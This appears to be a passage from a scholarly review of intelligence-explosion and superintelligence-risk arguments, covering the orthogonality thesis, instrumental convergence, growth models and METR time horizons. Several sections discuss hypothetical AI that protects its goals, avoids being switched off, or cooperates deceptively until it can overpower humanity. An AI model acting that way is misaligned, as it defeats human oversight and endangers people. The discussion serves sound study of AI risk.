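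Benthall also assumes that the system works autonomously, but developers buy chips and collect data for their AI systems. Although chips and data still aren't free, a self-improvement loop that includes the developers can draw on resources that a program working alone cannot.

### An ordinary, fuzzy concept

Vinding suspects that worries about an explosion come from treating intelligence as one special thing. Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, replies that the idea of an explosion only requires intelligence to exist in the way that strength does. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, which means he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. It may be impossible to say whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, but "strength" is still a useful word because the abilities it covers tend to go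 together. According to Alexander, the strength of people's two hands correlates at 0.76, and their verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlate at 0.72.

Alexander then imagines some steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger still. This is a small "strength explosion", and it isn't mysterious. People have done something similar with intelligence, for example by inventing writing and by adding iodine to diets that lacked it. Alexander thinks that AI systems might eventually design better chips than people can, which would make larger AI systems possible.

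This answers the charge that the idea is confused, but not Chollet's fifth premise. Alexander says he has shown only that an explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen. One box gives one boost, so an explosion would need a long row of boxes, each containing enough steroids for the person to open the next. If the lids get tighter faster than the person gets stronger, the process stops, much as it does when Chalmers's proportionality thesis fails.

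With a fuzzy concept of intelligence, we can say that Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but not that one machine is 30% more intelligent than another, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to exponential curves still stands. As evidence that abilities correlate in machines too, Alexander points out that GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both parts of the SAT.

Some defenders of the idea are willing to give up the word. When Chollet denied that humans are more intelligent than octopuses in any absolute sense, Yudkowsky answered that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that Chollet could call the difference whatever he liked. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "intelligence" as a label for capabilities rather than for whatever inner process produces them. It compares demanding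 a precise definition to asking about the chemistry of combustion in the middle of a forest fire.

Which concept of intelligence people choose may still affect what they prepare for. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence* (2025) describes realists, who see superintelligence as the main danger and seek a single solution, and pluralists, who see different threats in different fields and want a solution for each. Alexander's argument suggests that one can take an intelligence explosion seriously without being a strong realist.

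### Fast progress and slow effects

Chollet treated limits on capability and limits on impact as parts of the same objection, but recent sceptics have separated them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though they transformed society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations can adapt than on those improvements.

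Kapoor and colleagues chart views about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies take only the first seriously, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics. Others defend existing institutions and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously, a position they consider neglected.

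Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. An enthusiast may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic may reply that AI can speed up the search for drugs but not clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the bottleneck but think the next step is to ask how to widen it, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations or by reforming regulators. People can change institutional bottlenecks, unlike physical limits such as the speed of light.

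Kapoor and colleagues could be entirely right about medicine even if capability in AI research grew explosively, because a slow clinical trial delays a cure but not the next AI model. Other bottlenecks affect both fields. If it takes years to get permission for a power station, hospitals and AI developers will both have to wait for the electricity.

Kapoor and colleagues make a separate argument about capability. Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks with easily checked results, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. This is better evidence about the loop than Chollet's comparison with geniuses, because it comes from testing machines on the kind of work the loop requires. It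 could also go out of date quickly, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

An agent that could not write a publishable paper might still speed up research by writing code and running experiments for people who can. Even if agents began to write publishable papers, hospitals and courts might change little for years. Anyone who judged the speed of AI progress by its effects on such institutions could miss an intelligence explosion that was already under way.

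## Whether the case for dangerous superintelligence uses one word in two senses

A rapid intelligence explosion would not necessarily be a dangerous one. People who fear it usually add a claim about goals, and the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the meaning of "intelligence" changes when they do. Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
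2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

They accept each premise on some reading, but they think the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. They take the first to be about general intelligence, by which they mean human intelligence and more of it, including the ability to reflect on one's goals. They think the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to given goals. An argument that switches senses in this way does not establish its conclusion.

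### The orthogonality thesis

The second premise is a short version of the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals for a machine include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

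The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, not about how likely a machine is to have a bad goal, so the size of the risk depends on how machines get their goals.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He distinguishes this from rationality in a fuller sense, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says that the man could still be excellent at planning and therefore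 highly intelligent.

### Two attempted repairs

Müller and Cannon first take "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in both premises. People sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same, so Müller and Cannon think the second premise would need substantial new arguments.

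Müller and Cannon then try reading "intelligence" as instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaZero plays Go far better than any person, but it is no threat to anyone. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that works out that it could win more games if it had more computing power and nobody switched it off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because survival and resources are useful for almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon ask how a chess program would come to consider anything beyond its 64 squares. It would have to step outside the "frame" of the game, which they regard as a mark of general intelligence. If it could do that, they see no reason why it would not also ask whether winning at chess matters.

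Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. Believers in the risk suppose that the program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

Müller and Cannon's question is a good one for anyone who expects skill at chess to turn into ambition by itself. But a chess program seems to be confined to chess because its model of the world contains nothing else. A program with the same goal and a model that also covered electricity and engineers could work out that a power cut would lose it the game. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is the extreme case, because it considers every computable environment, yet they agree that it has no way to revise its rewards. Nobody can build AIXI, but it shows that a very wide frame and a fixed goal are at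 least consistent.

One of Müller and Cannon's own examples suggests the same. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general has a much wider frame than the soldier, but in the example she never asks whether to win the war, so she revises only her instrumental goals.

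### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He goes through four possibilities that Müller and Cannon raise for why a superintelligence might keep a bad goal:

1. It is unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rules this out, because a superintelligence can by definition do what people can.
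2. It is able to reflect on them but doesn't. He thinks it would often reflect on its instrumental goals, but how often it would reflect on its final goals is an open question and may depend on its design.
3. It reflects on its final goals but doesn't revise them. He expects this in nearly all cases.
4. It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones. He rules this out too, because an AI's goals just are whatever it acts to achieve.

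His argument for the third possibility is that an agent has to judge a change of goal by the goal it has at the time. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges "better" by the number of paperclips, and keeping its current goal will almost always lead to more of them.

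There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker obeys because that will leave more paperclips in existence. Bostrom gives a more ordinary case, in which an agent adopts the final goal of keeping its promises, and lets others verify this, so that they will make deals with it.

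The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not outgrow its goal of making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, not simply making paperclips.

Häggström points out that "accessible" is ambiguous when applied to the thoughts that the Go program supposedly cannot have. A superintelligence could *consider* any thought that a person can, but it might not *accept* it, since greater intelligence makes it harder to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. One thought on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. This is false if "utility" means wins at Go. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the program could recognise that the thought is true and still not be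 motivated by it.

The second answer is much better than the first. Müller and Cannon obviously didn't mean wins at Go, so the first answer makes their claim false only by changing its meaning. The second keeps their meaning and still gives the machine no motive to spare anyone.

Häggström also says that he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental. That seems too quick, because a person who wonders whether to give up law for music often has no fixed standard to consult. Häggström attributes this to human confusion about what our final goals are, if we have any. He may be right, but machines might be confused in the same way. His argument works for a machine that has one stable final goal and judges everything by it, but it doesn't show that training will produce such machines.

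### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, challenge the idea that an instrumentally rational agent must try to keep its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. On the first day she paints, as her goal requires. On the second day she stops, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall. She never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

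A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knowingly chooses something that will prevent it.

The critic seems right if what Marian wants is for the wall to end up blue. But an agent could instead want only to satisfy whatever goals it has at the time. Another participant contrasts the two kinds of agent by what they maximise:

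- Σ V<sub>now</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>), which scores the state of the world at every future time t by the agent's present goal
- Σ V<sub>t</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>), which scores each future state by the goal the agent will have then.

The first kind of agent will protect its goal, while the second will want to give itself very easy goals, which would make it useless to most developers. Southan and his co-authors claim only that dropping a goal is not irrational, not that machines will do it. If they are right, it is harder to predict that a superintelligence would keep a bad goal, but there is no reason to expect it to adopt a good one instead.

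In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) questions a later step in the case for danger. Sharadin supposes that an intelligent agent could have any goal, but doubts that existing accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal support the frightening kind of instrumental convergence.

### What if there are moral truths?

Häggström concedes that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal like making paperclips. He accepts that most of his reasoning would fail if three things were true:

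1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true but cannot rule it out, so he treats it as lowering the risk without removing it. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10%. Stuart Armstrong suggested an intermediate position to him, in which reflection might lead machines towards one of several stable goals. Developers would then need to make sure that a machine started close to a good one.

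Even the Tall Order might not save humanity. If the moral truth is that there should be as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the third condition doesn't follow from moral internalism, which about 41% of specialists accepted or leaned towards in a 2020 survey. In its strong form, internalism says that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. This is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would say that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Dung remarks that this "is not comforting". On his view, a superintelligence might write better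 ethics papers than any philosopher and have no motive to follow the advice in them.

### The argument without the word

Chalmers's method of elimination is to restate a claim without the disputed word. Without "intelligence", believers in the risk could say that machines may come to surpass people at planning, engineering and persuasion, and that such machines might escape human control and have final goals that conflict with human survival. This version doesn't depend on an ambiguous word. It also doesn't require superintelligence. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity even if it were superior only in some strategically important areas.

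Müller and Cannon could still object, but they would have to predict that a machine with these skills would also question its final goals and then give up the dangerous ones. The first part is plausible. The second needs evidence that they don't provide, because people sometimes revising their goals doesn't show that a different kind of mind would revise its goals in ways that are good for people.

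*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses a separate word for what Müller and Cannon have in mind: "Wisdom governs optimization; intelligence performs it." The question is then whether intelligent machines will also be wise. Myers and Everett suggest in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that many people tacitly assume better performance will make AI more moral.

### Learning facts and values together

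Present AI systems give some support to that assumption. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, because they absorb human values from the same texts that give them their knowledge. He says a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

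Heylighen also thinks that a machine with a single overriding goal would be paralysed. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, rust, meteorites and countless other things, and how the remedies might interact. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites but encourages rust. No computer could search through so many possibilities. People and language models cope because their many values rule out most options in advance.

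A machine needs only a plan good enough to work, not the best possible one. AlphaZero can't search through every game of Go, but it learned which moves deserve attention just from winning and losing, without absorbing anyone's values. This shows that a sense of what is relevant need not come from human values. It does not prove that a single goal could guide a machine everywhere, because Go is vastly simpler than the world.

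Heylighen's point about training is stronger. A model that has learned from people probably starts closer to human concerns than a machine programmed to count sand. Yet developers then train commercial language models by reinforcement, and Dung argues that this method can make a system excellent at pursuing almost any reward. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by circling forever. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of real-world skills from just any reward.

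Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If Railton is right, very capable machines will tend to be good at moral thinking. Dung replies that being good at moral thinking is not the same as wanting to be moral.

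### Does designing better AI require reflection on final goals?

AI research requires abilities that a chess program lacks. Suppose developers ask an AI system to reduce another model's errors on a medical test, and the system finds that some of the official answers are wrong. A good researcher would stop trying to raise the score and fix the test. This requires widening the frame, as Müller and Cannon say. But the researcher questions the test because it no longer serves its purpose, not because she doubts the value of medicine. For Good's loop, it seems enough that a machine can model the world well, including the people who supply its chips and data, and revise its instrumental goals.

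Choosing goals for a successor is closer to reflecting on final goals. A machine that wanted its successor to share its goal would have to describe that goal accurately and check that the successor had it. This might be very hard, but the machine could do it without asking whether the goal was worth having.

The machine need not even have the goal of becoming more intelligent. Bostrom expects many agents, though not all, to seek greater intelligence as a means to their goals. An agent with reliable expert advice might have little use for it. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. When developers are part of the loop, they can supply the goal of improving AI, whatever the machine would have chosen.

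Reflection might slow the loop down. A machine that considered whether it ought to build a more powerful successor might decide not to, perhaps because it couldn't be sure what the successor would do.

Heylighen doubts an explosion for a different reason. He argues that self-improvement has diminishing returns, because however much a system works on itself, it learns little about the outside world beyond the data it already has. This resembles Benthall's argument about data, and it would apply whether or not the machine reflected on its goals.

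### Understanding people without sharing their concerns

A machine that needed people's money or permission would also need social skill, and in people that skill usually comes with some concern for others. Bostrom observes that a member of an intelligent social species might be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. He says an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things".

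A machine that did not care about fairness could still understand how much people resent free-riders, and take care not to look like one. For as long as it needed people's help, it might be hard to tell apart from a machine that did care. Bostrom warns that a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate until it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, and then change its behaviour at once.

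"Need not" doesn't mean "will not", however. Bostrom allows that a detailed computer copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives. If Heylighen is right, language models inherit some human values as well, though further training could weaken them.

If we reserve the word "superintelligence" for machines whose reflection reliably leads them to humane goals, a superintelligence would look far less dangerous. It could still improve itself rapidly, because a machine with humane goals could be just as good at designing AI as one with other goals. If the word requires only the *ability* to reflect, the danger depends on whether reflection changes the machine's goals. If it requires only instrumental skill, the danger depends on whatever goals design and training produce.

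Choosing the first definition would not affect which machines companies build. A company could still build one that was excellent at AI research but never examined its final goals, and that machine would be no safer for failing to qualify as superintelligent. If skill at AI research came before the ability to examine goals, the self-improvement loop could also run through many generations of machines before producing one that considered whether its goals were good.

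## How the choice of measure changes forecasts of growth

Anyone who forecasts an intelligence explosion has to choose which quantity to measure. Several recent forecasts use a more specific equation than Bostrom's, one that economists developed to study the growth of knowledge. It gives exact answers, but they can change completely if the forecaster measures a different quantity.

### The standard model

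Let A be some measure of how good an AI system is. In the standard model, A grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × A<sup>r</sup>

The constant k sets the overall pace, and r sets how much each improvement helps with the next. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate at which it grows, so growth is exponential. That rate more than doubles if r is above 1 and less than doubles if r is below 1.

The value of r comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. As Ord presents it,

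dA/dt = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

where:

- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is its basic productivity.
- λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work.
- β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once A has quadrupled, the same researchers raise it by only half as large a percentage each year.

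Jones had human researchers in mind. If AI systems do the research instead, the amount of labour is L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing available and A is how efficiently the software uses it. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If C stays fixed, this is the standard model with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

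Suppose that λ is 0.7. A β of 0.5 then makes r equal to 1.2, and a β of 0.9 makes it 0.8. With k = 1 and A starting at 1, the model gives these values:

| Time | A when r = 0.8 | A when r = 1 | A when r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

When r is 1.2, A grows without bound as time approaches 5, which is called singular growth. When r is 0.8, A has reached only 32 by time 5. Yet at time 1 the highest value of A is less than a quarter above the lowest, so a rough measurement might not distinguish them.

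Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use the model usually expect it to stop fitting at some point, just as exponential growth stops fitting a colony of bacteria once it runs out of food. Before then, the model could still be the best simple description of a very large rise.

Estimating r from past progress is difficult. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates come from years when companies were also rapidly increasing the amount of computing they used. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind most language models, bring large gains when developers have a lot of computing but fairly small ones when they have little. An estimate that credits those gains to software alone may be too high for a future in which software improves but the supply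 of computing does not grow.

### An explosion of labour

The step from L to C × A works only because A measures computational efficiency. If A rises from 1 to 1,000, the same computers can do the work of 1,000 times as many AI researchers, but each researcher may be no cleverer than before. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that nobody who uses this model has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence. (Chollet also defines intelligence by efficiency, but he means efficiency in learning new skills.)

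A law firm that grew from ten junior clerks to ten thousand could read far more documents, but it might still have nobody able to argue a difficult appeal. Similarly, a vast number of AI researchers might test every obvious idea without ever having a good one. Ord still regards the labour model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could at any point work on making their successors more intelligent instead of cheaper to run.

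*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two kinds of improvement separately. When AI technology improves by 1%, the research that AI can do with a given amount of computing rises by η%, and the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Suppose μ is zero and AI can do everything except decide which experiments are worth running. The speed at which people make those decisions will eventually limit the pace of research, however large η is. If μ is positive, the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking as AI improves.

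According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the available estimates of r are for training efficiency, which is roughly how little computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. Nobody knows whether research effort brings similar returns on other measures of software quality, so an r of 1.2 for training efficiency would not show that r is 1.2, or even above 1, for the ability to have good ideas.

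### Generation time

The standard model treats improvement as continuous, but in practice a company has to design, train and test a system before using it to build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and shows that singular growth depends on it.

Suppose that r is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1. In the continuous model, A grows without limit as time approaches 1. Now suppose instead that improvement comes in yearly generations, each adding A² to A. A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but A remains finite after any number of years.

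The same is true of any loop with a fixed generation time. Only a finite number of generations can finish before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. The total is still finite if the generation time falls but never drops below some minimum, such as a week.

Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact conditions. Growth in steps is singular if and only if:

1. the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time
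2. the gains in A add up to more than any finite amount.

A loop that fails one condition can't have singular growth, however easily it meets the other. Suppose the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their total slowly grows past any finite number of years, so growth can't be singular, even if each generation multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. But if the nth generation takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years, all the generations together take only about 101 years. Growth is then singular even if the gains in A are just 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

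In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of how generation times might shrink. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, and he imagined AI taking over the research that kept it doubling. Suppose the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, computing speed passes every finite level within four years.

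The forecast depends heavily on whether the doubling time has a minimum. If factories need at least a month to produce faster chips, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then a month each. After about four years, computers get roughly 4,000 times faster every year, but their speed has no vertical asymptote.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software around itself, but they change only a small part of what makes AI better and would probably soon run out of improvements. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would be faster than exponential while generation times fell, become a very fast exponential when they stopped falling, and finally level off.

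This makes forecasting harder. Suppose a company's AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard model, rising growth rates imply singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, but this pattern could continue forever without doing so. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out singular growth unless we already know the form of the equation. Such measurements still provide some evidence, and he suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

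Proving that growth can't be singular wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. The growth curve would have the same basic shape, but governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond.

### Changing the scale

People who agree on which of two systems is better may still disagree about how much better it is. Chess players have Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against an opponent who never improves grow about tenfold each decade, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct because, as Ord explains, an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength.

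Taking logarithms in this way turns exponential growth into linear growth, and can turn faster-than-exponential growth into exponential growth. But it can't remove a vertical asymptote. If A passes 10, 100, 1,000 and every other finite level before some date, its logarithm passes 1, 2, 3 and every other finite level before the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. So if growth is singular by a given date on one of two similar measures, it is also singular by that date on the other.

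The same progress can look fast or slow depending on the measure. Engineers often record the average time between a machine's failures. Suppose an AI system fails once in 10 tasks, then once in 100, then once in 1,000. The gap between failures grows tenfold each time, while reliability, the percentage of tasks the system gets right, rises only from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If the time between failures went to infinity on some date, reliability would reach 100%. The system would be perfect at those tasks, which is unusual but possible, and nothing else would need to have happened.

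The two measures in that example describe the same ability, but a measure can also mislead by being too narrow. Someone could find that a system had become perfect at arithmetic and learn nothing about its ability to negotiate. Ord applies this point to computing power. Even with unlimited computing, current methods might not do well in fields where a program cannot reliably grade the answers, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks that a program can grade. Effective computing power could therefore go to infinity while a broader measure of intelligence levelled off, perhaps below the human level in some respects.

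### The METR time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

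A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, not how long it can work by itself. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

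For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the shape the standard model gives when r is above 1. That trend has continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

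Ord points out that the horizon resembles the time between failures, so it too could go to infinity without an intelligence explosion. An infinite horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at METR's kind of task, of any length. The system might still be slow to learn from a few examples, and another system might do harder tasks with much less computing. A longer horizon also does not by itself shorten the generation time, because it measures which tasks a system can complete, not how fast it completes them.

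METR built the original tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer could check. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new tests of AI systems that models designed useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing useful tests is part of AI research, so a self-improvement loop would need this ability as well as those the original horizon measured.

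Equal multiples of an AI system's time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above half an hour difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the doublings treats the two increases as equally difficult.

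Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for several such errors changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This is expected because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged.

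A different set of tasks can change the trend too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI performance in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, the companies' internal horizons would follow the same exponential with a delay. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but if that continues, the two measures will support very different forecasts of when AI can do long research projects by itself.

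### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objections

Chalmers says that his proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability, need only hold for one kind of system and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, 49 generations are enough.

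The speed of this growth depends on how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations take about four years if each lasts a month, but nearly a century if each lasts two years. Chalmers expects generations to be short because the machines will run on much faster hardware than brains, but this is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the thesis.

The thesis also depends on the scale. Suppose intelligence rises by 10% each generation, from 100 to 110 to 121. On a logarithmic scale, these values become 2, 2.041 and 2.083, so each generation adds the same amount and the percentage gain shrinks. The same machines therefore satisfy the thesis on the first scale but not on the second. Chalmers recognises this and restricts his argument to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence. That would exclude an obviously contrived scale, but it's hard to say whether an Elo rating or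 the odds of winning fits our intuition better.

Chalmers supports the thesis by saying that a 10% increase in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person, but whose abilities led to the computer, while the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad objects that the example comes from a single, very favourable moment, before anyone had made the easy discoveries in computing, so it can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. He also thinks it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. If the example is restated in terms of design ability, it is no longer clear that Turing's advantage was small, or that his computers had any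 design ability at all.

Both objections are convincing, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support. Thorstad also gives several reasons for thinking that it is false:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, every billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Keeping up the steady doubling of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.
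- **One bottleneck is enough.** If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the other tenth does not change, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast.
- **Physical limits get in the way.** Some transistors are already only about ten atoms across, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- **Performance lags behind computing power.** Researchers who studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil found that exponential increases in computing had brought only linear improvements.

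Thorstad also warns about extrapolation. A 1960 model fitted the history of world population very well with a hyperbola and implied that there would be infinitely many people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and he cites projections that the population will level off at around 11 billion.

The evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong, but the standard model already includes this as β. The forecast depends on whether β is greater than λ. Chips got steadily better for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers, and human researchers are expensive. In the labour model, AI itself supplies the extra researchers as it improves. Thorstad accepts that AI may have advantages as a researcher, but replies that the problems are hard no matter who works on them. That is true, but it leaves open how quickly the supply of researchers would grow in comparison.

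The argument from performance is weaker because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Two of the five examples are games scored by Elo rating, and a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad asks believers to name a measure that shows a consistent exponential rise, and METR's time horizon now shows one. But it covers a narrow range of tasks, and he could fairly ask why a longer horizon should bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI.

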